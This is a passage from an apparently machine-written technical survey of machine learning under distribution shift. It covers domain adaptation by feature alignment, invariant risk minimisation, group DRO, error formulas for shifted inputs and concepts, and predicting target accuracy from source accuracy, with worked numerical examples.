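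### Perfect alignment with the labels reversed

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, use a one-dimensional example to show how badly alignment can go wrong. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below it. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 above it. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ is 0.

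Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are uniform between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can do better than guess. In the source, features above ½ have label 1. In the target, features below ½ do. Whatever a classifier predicts for a given feature value is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

R_P(h∘g) + R_Q(h∘g) = 1

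for every h. The joint error has risen from 0 to 1. Better training on the source now makes the target error worse, and a classifier with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

The original inputs satisfy covariate shift, because a single rule gives the correct label in both domains. Alignment turns this into concept shift, because the same feature value has different labels in the source and target. Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces λ with a measure of how often the source and target labelling rules differ, but it does not help here because the rules differ at every feature value.

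Another feature extractor would have worked. It also adds 1 to source inputs, but it maps each target input x to 2 − x. The features are again uniform between 0 and 1, and in both domains those above ½ have label 1. Both extractors align the domains perfectly and allow a classifier with zero source error, but that classifier's target error is 100% with the first extractor and 0% with the second. The training objective has the same value for both, so minimising it does not favour the second.

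### What different class frequencies force

The classes in that example are equally common in both domains. If class frequencies differ, perfect alignment always causes errors. For two-way classification, Zhao and colleagues prove that

R_P(h∘g) + R_Q(h∘g) ≥ ½ [ √JS(P_y, Q_y) − √JS(P_g, Q_g) ]²,

where P_y and Q_y are the distributions of the labels, provided that the difference in brackets is not negative. Suppose that 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive. The JS divergence between the label distributions is 0.147. With perfectly aligned features the second term is zero, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.147/2, or about 0.07.

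A simpler argument gives a much larger lower bound on the combined error. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them must predict "positive" at the same rate, r, in both. Since 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, the source error is at least |r − 0.5| and the target error is at least |r − 0.9|. For any r, the two errors add up to at least 0.4. A classifier with no source errors has r = 0.5, so it must get at least 40% of the target wrong. The proof by Zhao and colleagues uses the same inequality for each domain, but converting it to JS divergence makes the resulting bound much weaker.

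Leaving the features unaligned can give much lower error. In the two-class example from the section on class frequencies, half the source patients and 10% of the target patients are sick, which is also a gap of 40 points. The best source classifier gets about 6% of each class wrong, so its errors in the two domains add up to about 11%. With perfectly aligned features, the two errors would add up to at least 40%.

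Using a different feature extractor for each domain doesn't avoid the problem, because the argument requires only that the resulting features have the same distribution. When the proportion of positives differs between domains, a classifier can be free of errors in both only if the feature distributions differ too. If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, guessing "target" whenever such a classifier predicts a positive label would identify the domain correctly 70% of the time. If the domain classifier's accuracy is below 70%, some label errors are unavoidable.

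When the class frequencies are equal, neither argument rules out a perfect classifier, although the one-dimensional example shows that alignment can still fail completely.

### Target accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training DANN on house numbers and two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. On all four source-target pairs they tested, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The datasets had somewhat different class frequencies.

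Two further experiments made the class frequencies differ much more. The first removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the whole of USPS. The second kept only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the MNIST zeros. If the classes were equally common originally, the reduced group falls from 50% to 23% of the source in both cases. Perfect alignment would then force the source and target errors to add up to at least 27%. The decline was larger than in the original experiments and much larger than the variation between five repeated runs.

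A decline in target accuracy does not by itself prove that alignment caused it, because a network can also overfit the source. Ganin and colleagues saw target accuracy fall slightly late in training on the office photographs, but it fell far more when they switched the domain classifier off, so alignment was limiting the decline. The experiments with unbalanced digits support the theory better, because the decline grew with the difference in class frequencies, as predicted. In practice, stopping training at peak target accuracy is difficult because finding the peak requires target labels.

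### Aligning one class at a time

A more precise aim is to make the features within each class have the same distribution in source and target. A classifier then has the same error rate on each class in both domains, so its target error is at most its source error times the largest ratio Q(y)/P(y). If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, that ratio is 1.8, and a source error of 2% guarantees a target error of at most 3.6%. Matching the features within each class is difficult because the target labels are unknown.

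*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) gives the domain classifier the class predictions as well as the features. Its method, CDAN, multiplies every feature by every class probability, so 256 features and 31 classes produce 7,936 numbers. For larger networks, it uses random projections to keep the number manageable.

However, the same label predictor computes the predictions from the features in both domains, so the predictions add no information beyond the features. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) therefore proves that CDAN and DANN have the same objective when domain classifiers are unlimited. Any advantage of CDAN must come from the limits of real domain classifiers or from easier training. CDAN has done well in experiments, and *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026), which adapts a sound classifier from one recording device to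 another, credits it with more effective alignment than DANN. CDAN would still fail on the one-dimensional example, because identical features lead to identical predictions in both domains.

Shui and colleagues instead use the network's predictions as provisional target labels, or *pseudo-labels*, and match each source class with the target inputs assigned to it. This works if most pseudo-labels are right, but Shui and colleagues warn that wrong ones align the wrong classes and can lower target accuracy. In the one-dimensional example with the harmful extractor, a classifier with no source errors assigns label 1 to target features above ½. These have the same distribution as the source features with label 1, so the matching loss is zero even though every pseudo-label is wrong.

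Weighting each source example by Q(y)/P(y) before comparing the domains corrects for unequal class frequencies. If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, positive source examples get a weight of 1.8 and negative ones 0.2. The weighted source then also has 90% positives, so alignment no longer forces any errors.

The weights have to come from a method such as BBSE, which assumes label shift. Here the assumption needs to hold only for the learned features, not for the raw inputs, a condition that *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls *generalised label shift*. The procedure is partly circular, because estimating good weights requires features that are already aligned within each class, and learning such features requires good weights. Errors in the weights also lead to errors in the predictions. If the analyst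 estimates that 70% of the target is positive when 90% is, a classifier with no source errors on perfectly aligned features will predict "positive" for 70% of the target and get at least 20% of it wrong.

Shui and colleagues combine reweighting with class-by-class matching, and add ordinary alignment to improve the early pseudo-labels. They report better results with all three than with only one or two. But even the combination cannot detect reversed labels when the classes are balanced and the features match.

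### Comparing the methods

Comparing results from different papers is a poor way to judge which method is best. For adaptation from Amazon to webcam photographs, Ganin and colleagues report 73.0% accuracy for DANN, and Sun and Saenko report 66.4% for Deep CORAL. But the unadapted networks in the two papers also differ, at 64.2% and 61.6%. The MMD method scores 68.5% in the first paper and 63.8% in the second, where Sun and Saenko applied it only to the last layer. This 4.7-point difference for a single method is larger than many of the improvements reported for new methods.

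The RLSbench study described earlier is more informative because it compared many methods under the same conditions. Nearly all its image methods failed when class frequencies changed severely, which fits the argument that alignment forces errors in that case. Alignment is therefore easiest to justify when the class frequencies are known to be similar, for example when two devices record the same scenes side by side.

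## Looking for what stays constant across several training domains

Feature alignment needs unlabelled inputs from the target domain, which may not exist at training time. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a speech recognition service, which cannot retrain on recordings of every new speaker. *Domain generalisation* is the task of using labelled data from several domains, such as different speakers or hospitals, to train a predictor that also works in a domain that supplied no data, not even unlabelled data.

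Some assumption about the new domain is unavoidable, because for any fixed predictor there is a distribution on which it does badly. The simplest is that the new domain is a mixture of the training domains. If a share πᵢ of its examples comes from domain i, any predictor's risk there is the weighted average Σ πᵢRᵢ(f). For new domains that are only close to a mixture, Albuquerque and colleagues prove that under covariate shift

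R_new(f) ≤ Σ πᵢRᵢ(f) + γ + ε,

where γ is the distance from the new domain to the nearest mixture and ε is the largest distance between any two training domains. Both distances are versions of the HΔH-divergence. The team uses the bound to justify aligning the training domains with one another, which reduces ε. But if the new domain is an exact mixture, its risk equals the weighted average, so ε only makes the bound looser. Aligning the training domains may still help if it also brings the new domain closer to them, but the bound does not guarantee this.

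### Features that predict the same way everywhere

A more ambitious assumption is that some features predict the label in the same way in every domain, including domains unlike any mixture of the training data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the example of telling cows from camels. If most cows in the training photos stand on grass and most camels on sand, a network can learn to recognise the background and then fail on a cow at the beach. Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass in photos from one country and 90% in another. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable, but shuffling the collections together loses this information.

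They also give a numerical example with two features. In each domain, x₁ has variance v, the outcome y is x₁ plus noise of variance v, and x₂ is y plus noise of variance 1. So x₁ causes y, and y causes x₂. The two training domains have v = 10 and v = 20. Least squares on both features gives x₁ a weight of 1/(v + 1) and x₂ a weight of v/(v + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first domain, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Least squares on x₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both domains.

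The unstable feature is very useful as long as nothing changes. In the first domain, the mean squared error is 0.91 with both features and 10 with x₁ alone. Suppose v stays at 10 but the sensor that measures x₂ breaks and always reads 0. The error of the model with both features rises to 18.3, while the model with x₁ alone stays at 10.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) had used the same idea in the opposite direction, to discover causes. A model based on the causes of y should keep working when someone intervenes on other variables. The paper's method, *invariant causal prediction*, therefore collects all the models that predict equally well in every experimental setting. The causal model is one of them with high probability, but there may be others. For example, if the settings are all the same, every model is invariant.

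Arjovsky and colleagues point out two obstacles to using this method for machine learning. The method searches over subsets of the variables, and 1,000 variables have about 10³⁰¹ subsets. It also assumes that the measured variables cause one another in a meaningful way, which pixels do not. The causal variables in a photograph are features such as an animal's shape, which a model has to extract from the pixels.

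### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) tries to learn such features. It looks for a feature extractor Φ for which a single classifier w is the best choice in every training domain:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises Rₑ(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every training domain e.

The problem has two levels, because checking the condition for a single Φ means finding the best classifier in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a penalty. Let f be the whole predictor and s a number that multiplies its outputs. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

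Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + κ · (dRₑ(s·f)/ds at s = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce the loss in domain e. κ sets the weight of the penalty. In the example with two features, the model that uses only x₁ has a derivative of zero in both domains. If we fit a model with both features to the first domain, its predictions are about 2% too small in the second, so it incurs a penalty there.

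The best-known test uses coloured digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so no classifier that uses only the digit's shape can be right more than 75% of the time. Each image is red or green, and the colour matches the label for 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

| Method | Accuracy, training domains | Accuracy, test domain |
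|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM comes close to the network that never saw the colours. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that IRM's settings, such as κ, were chosen using accuracy on the test domain, which nobody could measure in practice. When they used random settings for both methods, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss. Choosing the settings using the training domains alone, however, would have selected a model notably worse than one that always outputs zero.

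### One more domain than spurious dimensions

Colour is a single spurious feature, and two domains were enough to expose it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask how many domains are needed when there are more such features. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1, and the learner sees only a mixture of two groups of Gaussian features. The stable features have mean y·μ, where μ is the same in every domain. The spurious features have mean y·μₑ, where μₑ differs between domains. The learner has unlimited data from each training domain.

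IRM finds the best stable predictor if and only if there are more than d_s training domains, where d_s is the number of dimensions of the spurious features. This result assumes that the mixing is linear and the training domains are in general position. To see how IRM can fail with too few domains, suppose there are two training hospitals and two spurious features, A and B, with the same noise everywhere. In the first hospital, A averages 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, while B is uninformative. In the second, the roles are reversed. The sum A + B then averages 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones in both hospitals, so the best classifier gives it the same weight in both. IRM therefore treats the sum as a stable feature and uses it because it reduces the training error. In a new hospital where A and B both average −1 for sick patients and 1 for healthy ones, the sum averages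 −2 for sick patients.

A third training hospital can expose the problem. Suppose both features average 1 for sick patients there. A combination aA + bB then averages a in the first hospital, b in the second and a + b in the third. These are equal only if a and b are both zero, so no combination of spurious features looks stable any more. In general, each domain adds one equation and each spurious dimension adds one unknown weight, and ruling out every combination takes one more domain than there are spurious dimensions.

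With 24 hospitals, as in the sepsis study, IRM could therefore eliminate at most 23 spurious dimensions. If there are 1,000 spurious dimensions and ten training domains, a predictor can satisfy the IRM condition and still use 991 of them. More patients from the same hospitals would not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data from each. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that a number of domains roughly proportional to the input dimension is sufficient, but they thought this was pessimistic because two or three were often enough in their experiments, which had at most ten spurious dimensions.

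Kamath and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for domains whose probabilities vary smoothly (strictly, analytically) with a few parameters. If the number of possible inputs is finite, almost any two training domains are enough to determine which features are stable across the whole family. The two results are compatible because finitely many inputs can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways, and each unstable grouping looks stable only for exceptional pairs of domains. Continuous features can be combined in infinitely many ways, so some unstable combination looks stable in any given pair. Digital images are finite in number, but there are so many that some unstable features would be almost exactly stable in both training domains, and no one could distinguish them from stable features using a sample of realistic size.

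### When the features mix non-linearly

For non-linear mixing, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor to show how little the penalty may guarantee. The construction places a ball around the typical spurious features of each class in each training domain. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the stable features, and outside them it behaves like a predictor from ordinary training. In high dimensions, nearly all the training data lie inside the balls, for the same reason that inputs in the running example lie at a predictable distance from the origin. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and balls of √2 times the typical radius, the theorem bounds the share of training inputs outside the balls at about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵.

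No training set would contain such an input, so this predictor looks the same as the ideal one during training. In a new domain whose spurious features lie far enough from all the balls, it matches an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every input. If the spurious features also reverse strongly enough there, its error is above roughly 97%.

The theorem shows that such a predictor nearly satisfies the IRM objective, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction depends on domains that barely overlap, which lets the predictor memorise where the training domains are. When the same feature values occur in many domains with different labels, as in the coloured digits, the predictor cannot memorise the domains.

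### What the practical penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found that approximating IRM with IRMv1 causes a separate problem, even with unlimited data and a single spurious feature. They reduced each coloured digit to two numbers, one for shape and one for colour, each either 1 or −1. Shape now matches the label 90% of the time in every domain. Colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains, and 10% in the test domain. The table shows the loss, which is half the mean squared error.

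| Predictor | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, penalty forced to zero | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version relies on colour more than ordinary training does. When shape and colour both indicate 1, it predicts 0.96, while the average label for such images in the first training domain is 0.95. When shape indicates 1 and colour indicates −1, it predicts 0.29, while the average is 0.38. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, so scaling both up or down would not reduce the loss, and the penalty is zero. The exact condition rules out this predictor because it compares the average label with the prediction separately for each feature value.

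Training on more domains of this kind would not help. The derivative changes linearly with the reliability of the colour, so if it is zero in two domains, it is zero in all of them. In this case the harm is only to confidence, since all three trained predictors follow the shape and classify every image the same way. With real networks on coloured digit images, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ordinary training.

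Finite samples cause a further difficulty. With three training domains in which the colour is wrong for 10%, 20% and 30% of images and the shape for 25%, the exact penalty gives a good stable predictor. Kamath and colleagues changed these rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might, and the only predictor that still satisfied the condition was the one that always outputs 0. A moderate κ avoids this, but there is no known principled way to choose it without data from the new domain.

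### Minimising the worst group's loss

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) has a more modest aim. The analyst divides the training data into known groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and minimises the largest of the group risks:

minimise max_g R_g(f) over f.

Its guarantee holds because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Suppose a classifier misidentifies 1% of cows on grass and 40% of cows on sand. If 95% of the training cows stand on grass, its average error is about 3%, but it would be 20.5% in a country where half the cows stand on sand. A classifier with an error of 8% in each group does worse on the training data, but its error is 8% for every mixture of the two groups.

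The guarantee does not extend to new groups, such as cows in snow. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the solution to a robust problem of this kind also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the groups' losses. In the example with two features, minimising any weighted average of the training domains' losses gives x₂ a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95. Group DRO would therefore depend heavily on x₂ and fail when the sensor breaks.

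The group DRO objective can be ineffective for large neural networks. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, explain that a network that fits its training data perfectly has almost no loss in any group, including the one with the largest loss. Ordinary training already achieves this, and some groups have high error only on new examples. Importance weights lose their effect on large networks for a similar reason.

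The remedy was to stop the network from fitting the data perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more than usual or by stopping training early. Group DRO then raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and a language task, while average accuracy stayed high. The groups have to be known in advance, and each needs enough examples to estimate its loss, which is difficult when there are many possible backgrounds, cameras and hospitals.

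### Ordinary training is hard to beat

DomainBed, a collection of image tasks with several domains each, lets researchers compare these methods under the same conditions. According to Kamath and colleagues, its creators, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, found that ordinary training on the pooled domains did as well as the best specialised methods when it used modern networks and data augmentation. Albuquerque and colleagues also describe ordinary training as a strong baseline, although their own alignment method did better in their tests.

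WILDS, published in 2021, collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and photographs from new wildlife cameras. Models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse in the new domains than in familiar ones, and the specialised methods available at the time did not close the gap.

In 2024, Nastl and Hardt tested the causal premise on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they compared models that used only features likely to be causes of the outcome with models that used every feature. On all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were more accurate, both in the domains they were trained on and in new ones.

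These results are consistent with the theory, because a stable predictor is best only if the spurious features change enough. In the original coloured digits, a model trained in the ordinary way predicts essentially from colour, so its accuracy in a new domain is about the share of images whose colour matches the label. The best stable predictor is right 75% of the time, so ignoring colour helps only if colour matches fewer than 75% of labels in the new domain. If the match stays between the 80% and 90% seen in training, ignoring colour lowers accuracy by 5 to 15 points. Ordinary training will therefore do better on a benchmark whose spurious features remain fairly reliable, even if the same model would fail badly after a larger change.

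The premise may also be wrong for the recorded features. In the census data from California and Puerto Rico, much of the apparent change in the rule came from a missing variable, English proficiency. If a table omits an important cause whose distribution differs between places, the remaining causes will not predict the outcome the same way everywhere. Effects of the outcome can then be useful predictors, because they carry information about the missing cause.

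### An unknown projection shared by source and target

The number of training domains matters less if the learner can get a few labels from the target. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, combine such labels with an assumption like IRM's, for one source and one target. They assume that a known class of feature maps contains at least one map that meets three conditions:

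- It keeps all the information needed to predict source labels, with a gap between the classes.
- It places every target input close to some source input.
- Source and target inputs that it places close together have the same most likely label.

A learner that knew this map could classify each target input by its nearest source neighbours in feature space, and with enough source data its error would approach the lowest possible. The distance between the original distributions would not matter. Suppose that in the running example the label is 1 when β·x > 0, with β perpendicular to δ. Projection onto β then makes the source and target identical and keeps the labels, whereas the divergence bound on the error was 89%. (The theorem also requires bounded inputs and a gap between the classes, so it does not strictly cover this example.)

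Finding the map is the difficult part. In the 2024 version of the paper, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove what data this requires. Labelled source data are enough if every map that meets the first condition also meets the other two. In the running example, projecting onto any direction other than β loses source accuracy, so the source labels identify β. Unlabelled target inputs can rule out maps that preserve source accuracy but leave target inputs far from the source.

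If a map passes both checks but gives the wrong target labels, the learner needs some true target labels to detect the error. The one-dimensional example in which alignment could reverse the labels is essentially such a case, and a single target label would be enough to choose between its two feature extractors.

To choose among many maps, the learner builds a nearest-neighbour classifier from the source data for each map and keeps the one with the fewest errors on m labelled target examples. The number of labels it needs depends on the *distance dimension* ∂ of the class of maps. Each map answers questions of the form "are inputs a and b at least as far apart as c and d?", and ∂ is the VC dimension of the resulting set of yes-or-no rules. With n source examples, where n is large enough, the target error is within ε of the lowest possible with probability at least 1 − η if m is at least a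 constant times

[∂ ln(n + ∂) + ln(1/η)] / ε².

For maps that select K of D coordinates, ∂ is at most K log D, which is about 100 when selecting 10 coordinates out of 1,000. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to select those 10. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 11,500 target labels are enough to choose a selection whose error is within 10 percentage points of the best, with 95% confidence. A nearest-neighbour method trained only on target labels in all 1,000 dimensions could need vastly more.

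For general linear maps, the bound on ∂ is D², or a million in 1,000 dimensions. A linear classifier trained directly on target labels has a VC dimension of 1,001, so direct training has the better guarantee if a linear rule fits the target. The shared projection helps most when the labelling rule is complicated but depends on only a few of the measured features. Even then, the theorem does not give a sufficient number of source examples, because that number depends on the unknown distributions.

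## How target accuracy relates to source accuracy

Most of the guarantees so far are worst-case bounds, such as the divergence bound of 89% on the error of a perfect classifier in the running example. If we fully specify the distributions and the learning method, we can sometimes calculate the target error exactly.

### Least squares in the running example

Suppose y = β·x plus noise of variance σ² in both domains. Until now the linear model had learned β exactly, but a real one has to estimate it. Let b be the ordinary least-squares estimate from n source examples. Its *excess error* is the average of ((b − β)·x)² over new inputs, which is the part of the mean squared error that comes from estimating β. We can calculate it in three steps:

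1. Given the training inputs, b − β has mean zero and covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where each row of X is a training input.
2. For n Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ in d dimensions, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1), provided that n > d + 1.
3. New inputs affect the result only through M = E_Q[xxᵀ], the matrix of average products of their coordinates.

The average excess error is therefore

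σ² · Tr(MΣ⁻¹)/(n − d − 1).

*Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington) gives this formula for target inputs with mean zero, and the same steps work for a shifted mean.

In the running example, Σ = I. M is I for source inputs, with trace 1,000, and I + δδᵀ for target inputs, with trace 1,010. With n = 10,000, the excess error is 1,000/8,999 = 0.1111 times the noise variance on the source and 1,010/8,999 = 0.1122 times on the target, so it is 1% higher on the target. Even if every mean moved by a full standard deviation, the excess error would only double.

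Other shifts increase the error much more. Suppose half the coordinates have variance 1.9 in the source and the other half 0.1, and the target swaps the two halves. The means and the total variance stay the same, but the trace becomes 500 × 0.1/1.9 + 500 × 1.9/0.1, or about 9,526. The excess error on the target is then 1.06σ², about 9.5 times that on the source. The source data determine the coefficients of the low-variance coordinates poorly, which has little effect on the error until those coordinates vary more. A shift can also reduce the error. If the target had variance 2 in the half with high source variance and 0 in the other, the excess error would be about half that on the source.

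For a given shift, the ratio of target to source excess error does not depend on n. If we train models on different amounts of data and plot their average target excess error against their average source excess error, the points lie on a straight line through the origin. The slope is 1.01 for the running example and 9.5 for the swapped variances.

### More parameters than examples

The excess error given by the formula grows without limit as n approaches d. With 1,100 examples, it is about ten times the noise variance. Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so Tripuraneni and colleagues study a model that allows this. Their *random-feature model* is a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights keep their random initial values. Training fits only the output weights, by ridge regression.

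In this analysis, the number of inputs d, the number of hidden units N and the number of examples n grow together in fixed ratios, and the error converges to a value that depends on those ratios. Simulations with 512 inputs agreed well with the formulas. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and the same total variance in both domains, so only the covariance shifts.

The analysis includes a way to rank shifts. For each principal direction of the source, let λ be the source variance along it and r the target variance. A shift is *hard* if r/λ never rises as λ grows, so that the target has relatively more variance where the source has little. It is *easy* if r/λ never falls. The swapped variances are a hard shift, since r/λ is 19 in the poorly covered half and 0.05 in the other. Two shifts can be compared by replacing r/λ with the ratio of their target variances. If that ratio rises and then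 falls, the ranking does not apply, and which shift does more damage may depend on the width of the network.

Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that a harder shift never gives a lower error if the label noise is below a threshold. For ReLU units and inputs of variance 1, the threshold is a noise variance of about 0.36. In an example with a noise variance of 4, the error rose as the shift became easier.

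Extra hidden units help under shift once N exceeds n. When N is close to n, the network can only just fit every label and needs very large output weights to fit the noise. With more units, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and the method uses the setting with the smallest weights. Without a ridge penalty, adding units beyond n never increases the error on either domain or widens the gap between a harder shift and an easier one.

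In the same regime, the source and target errors both have the form

A + B · n/(N − n),

where A and B differ between the domains but do not depend on N. The factor n/(N − n) is 1 when there are twice as many units as examples and 0.1 when there are eleven times as many. Because the same factor appears in both errors, we can eliminate it:

target error = constant + slope × source error.

The slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare this with published accuracies of ImageNet classifiers, where the slope was 1.37 on greyscale images and 0.95 on images whose labels people agreed on. This fits the prediction only loosely, because those classifiers differed in much more than width. The relation in the model is clearly curved when there are fewer units than examples.

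### When more source data makes the target worse

These results assume that the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn) studies ridge regression when this rule changes. The coefficients are β in the source and β′ in the target, while the input distribution stays the same.

Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and leave out the noise in the target labels. Without any data the model predicts 0, and its target error is ‖β′‖². With unlimited source data it learns β, and its target error is ‖β − β′‖². The second is smaller only if

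β·β′ > ½‖β‖².

When dimension and sample size grow together and the ridge penalty is the best one for the source, the target error moves steadily from its value with no data to its value with unlimited source data. If the second value is higher, more source data improves the model on the source and makes it worse on the target. This happens if the coefficients shrink to less than half their size between source and target, if they keep their size but turn by more than 60 degrees, or if more than half of a set of equally important features stop mattering. The amount of label noise does not affect whether it happens. If the coefficients change from β to −β, the target error rises from ‖β‖² with no data to 4‖β‖² with unlimited source data.

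When the features have different variances, the target error can change direction as data accumulates. A model needs more data to learn the coefficients of low-variance features, so if those coefficients changed, its target error can fall at first and rise later. Nguyen and colleagues also trained transformers to infer a linear rule in 32 dimensions from examples in the prompt. The transformers' errors agreed closely with the theory, and longer prompts made predictions worse when the rule had changed enough.

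### Accuracy on the line

Real networks and datasets do not satisfy these assumptions, but their source and target accuracies often follow a line too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks, and tested each on data from the source and from a shifted target. They plotted accuracies on the *probit* scale, which converts an accuracy p to the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

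The table shows R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

| Source | Target | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected images | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Newly collected images | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
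| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of source data moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining on other data can put a model above the line, as a later section describes. The divergence bounds do not predict this pattern. They only limit how far target accuracy can be from source accuracy, whereas the measured target accuracies were well below the source accuracies but highly predictable from them.

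Miller and colleagues offer a simple explanation for linear classifiers. Suppose the two classes are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A classifier with weights θ and no intercept has a source accuracy of θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖) on the probit scale. In the target, let the mean become aμ + bu, where u is a random direction of length 1, and let the standard deviation become cσ. The target accuracy on the probit scale is then

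(a/c) × (source accuracy on the probit scale) + b(θ·u)/(cσ‖θ‖).

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen independently of it, so the last term is small. With probability at least 1 − η, its absolute value is at most (b/(cσ)) · √(2 ln(2/η)/d). For example, with d = 1,000, a = 0.7, b = σ and c = 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on the source will have between 90.6% and 93.1% accuracy on the target, with probability at least 95%.

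The argument fails if the shift is related to what the models have learned, because u is then no longer random relative to θ. It also fails if the shift changes the shape of the covariance. Adding Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction does this to images, because their natural variation is concentrated in a few directions. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

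Source and target accuracy had no clear linear relationship on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides in which the target is a hospital missing from the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

### Estimating the line without target labels

Predicting target accuracy from the line requires its slope and intercept, and measuring those directly takes target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates them from unlabelled data. The *agreement* of two models is how often they give the same answer. When accuracies follow a line, the agreements between pairs of models follow nearly the same line on the probit scale.

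Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84.1% of source inputs and 61.8% of target inputs, and another pair agrees on 97.7% and 88.5%. On the probit scale, these points are (1, 0.3) and (2, 1.2), so the line through them has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.6. A model with 93.3% source accuracy, or 1.5 on the probit scale, should then score 0.75 on the target, or 77.3% accuracy. As we saw earlier, the raw disagreement between two copies of a network can be a poor estimate of its target error. This method corrects the estimate by also using source labels and several pairs of models.

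The relation between agreement and accuracy has been observed in practice, but it cannot hold for every shift. Reversing all the target labels would leave every agreement unchanged but change an accuracy of 77% to 23%. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also notes that neither line holds in all cases.

Spurious features seem to be a common cause of failure. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for predicting accuracy fail when the target's subgroups combine a class with an attribute that is strongly but spuriously correlated with it. The failure disappeared when the subgroups were the seven classes of PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where the rank correlation for agreement was between 0.68 and 0.92.

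### Lines that slope the wrong way

On some datasets, the models that do better on the source do worse on the target. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) re-examined Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks trained from different random starts and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training raised source accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

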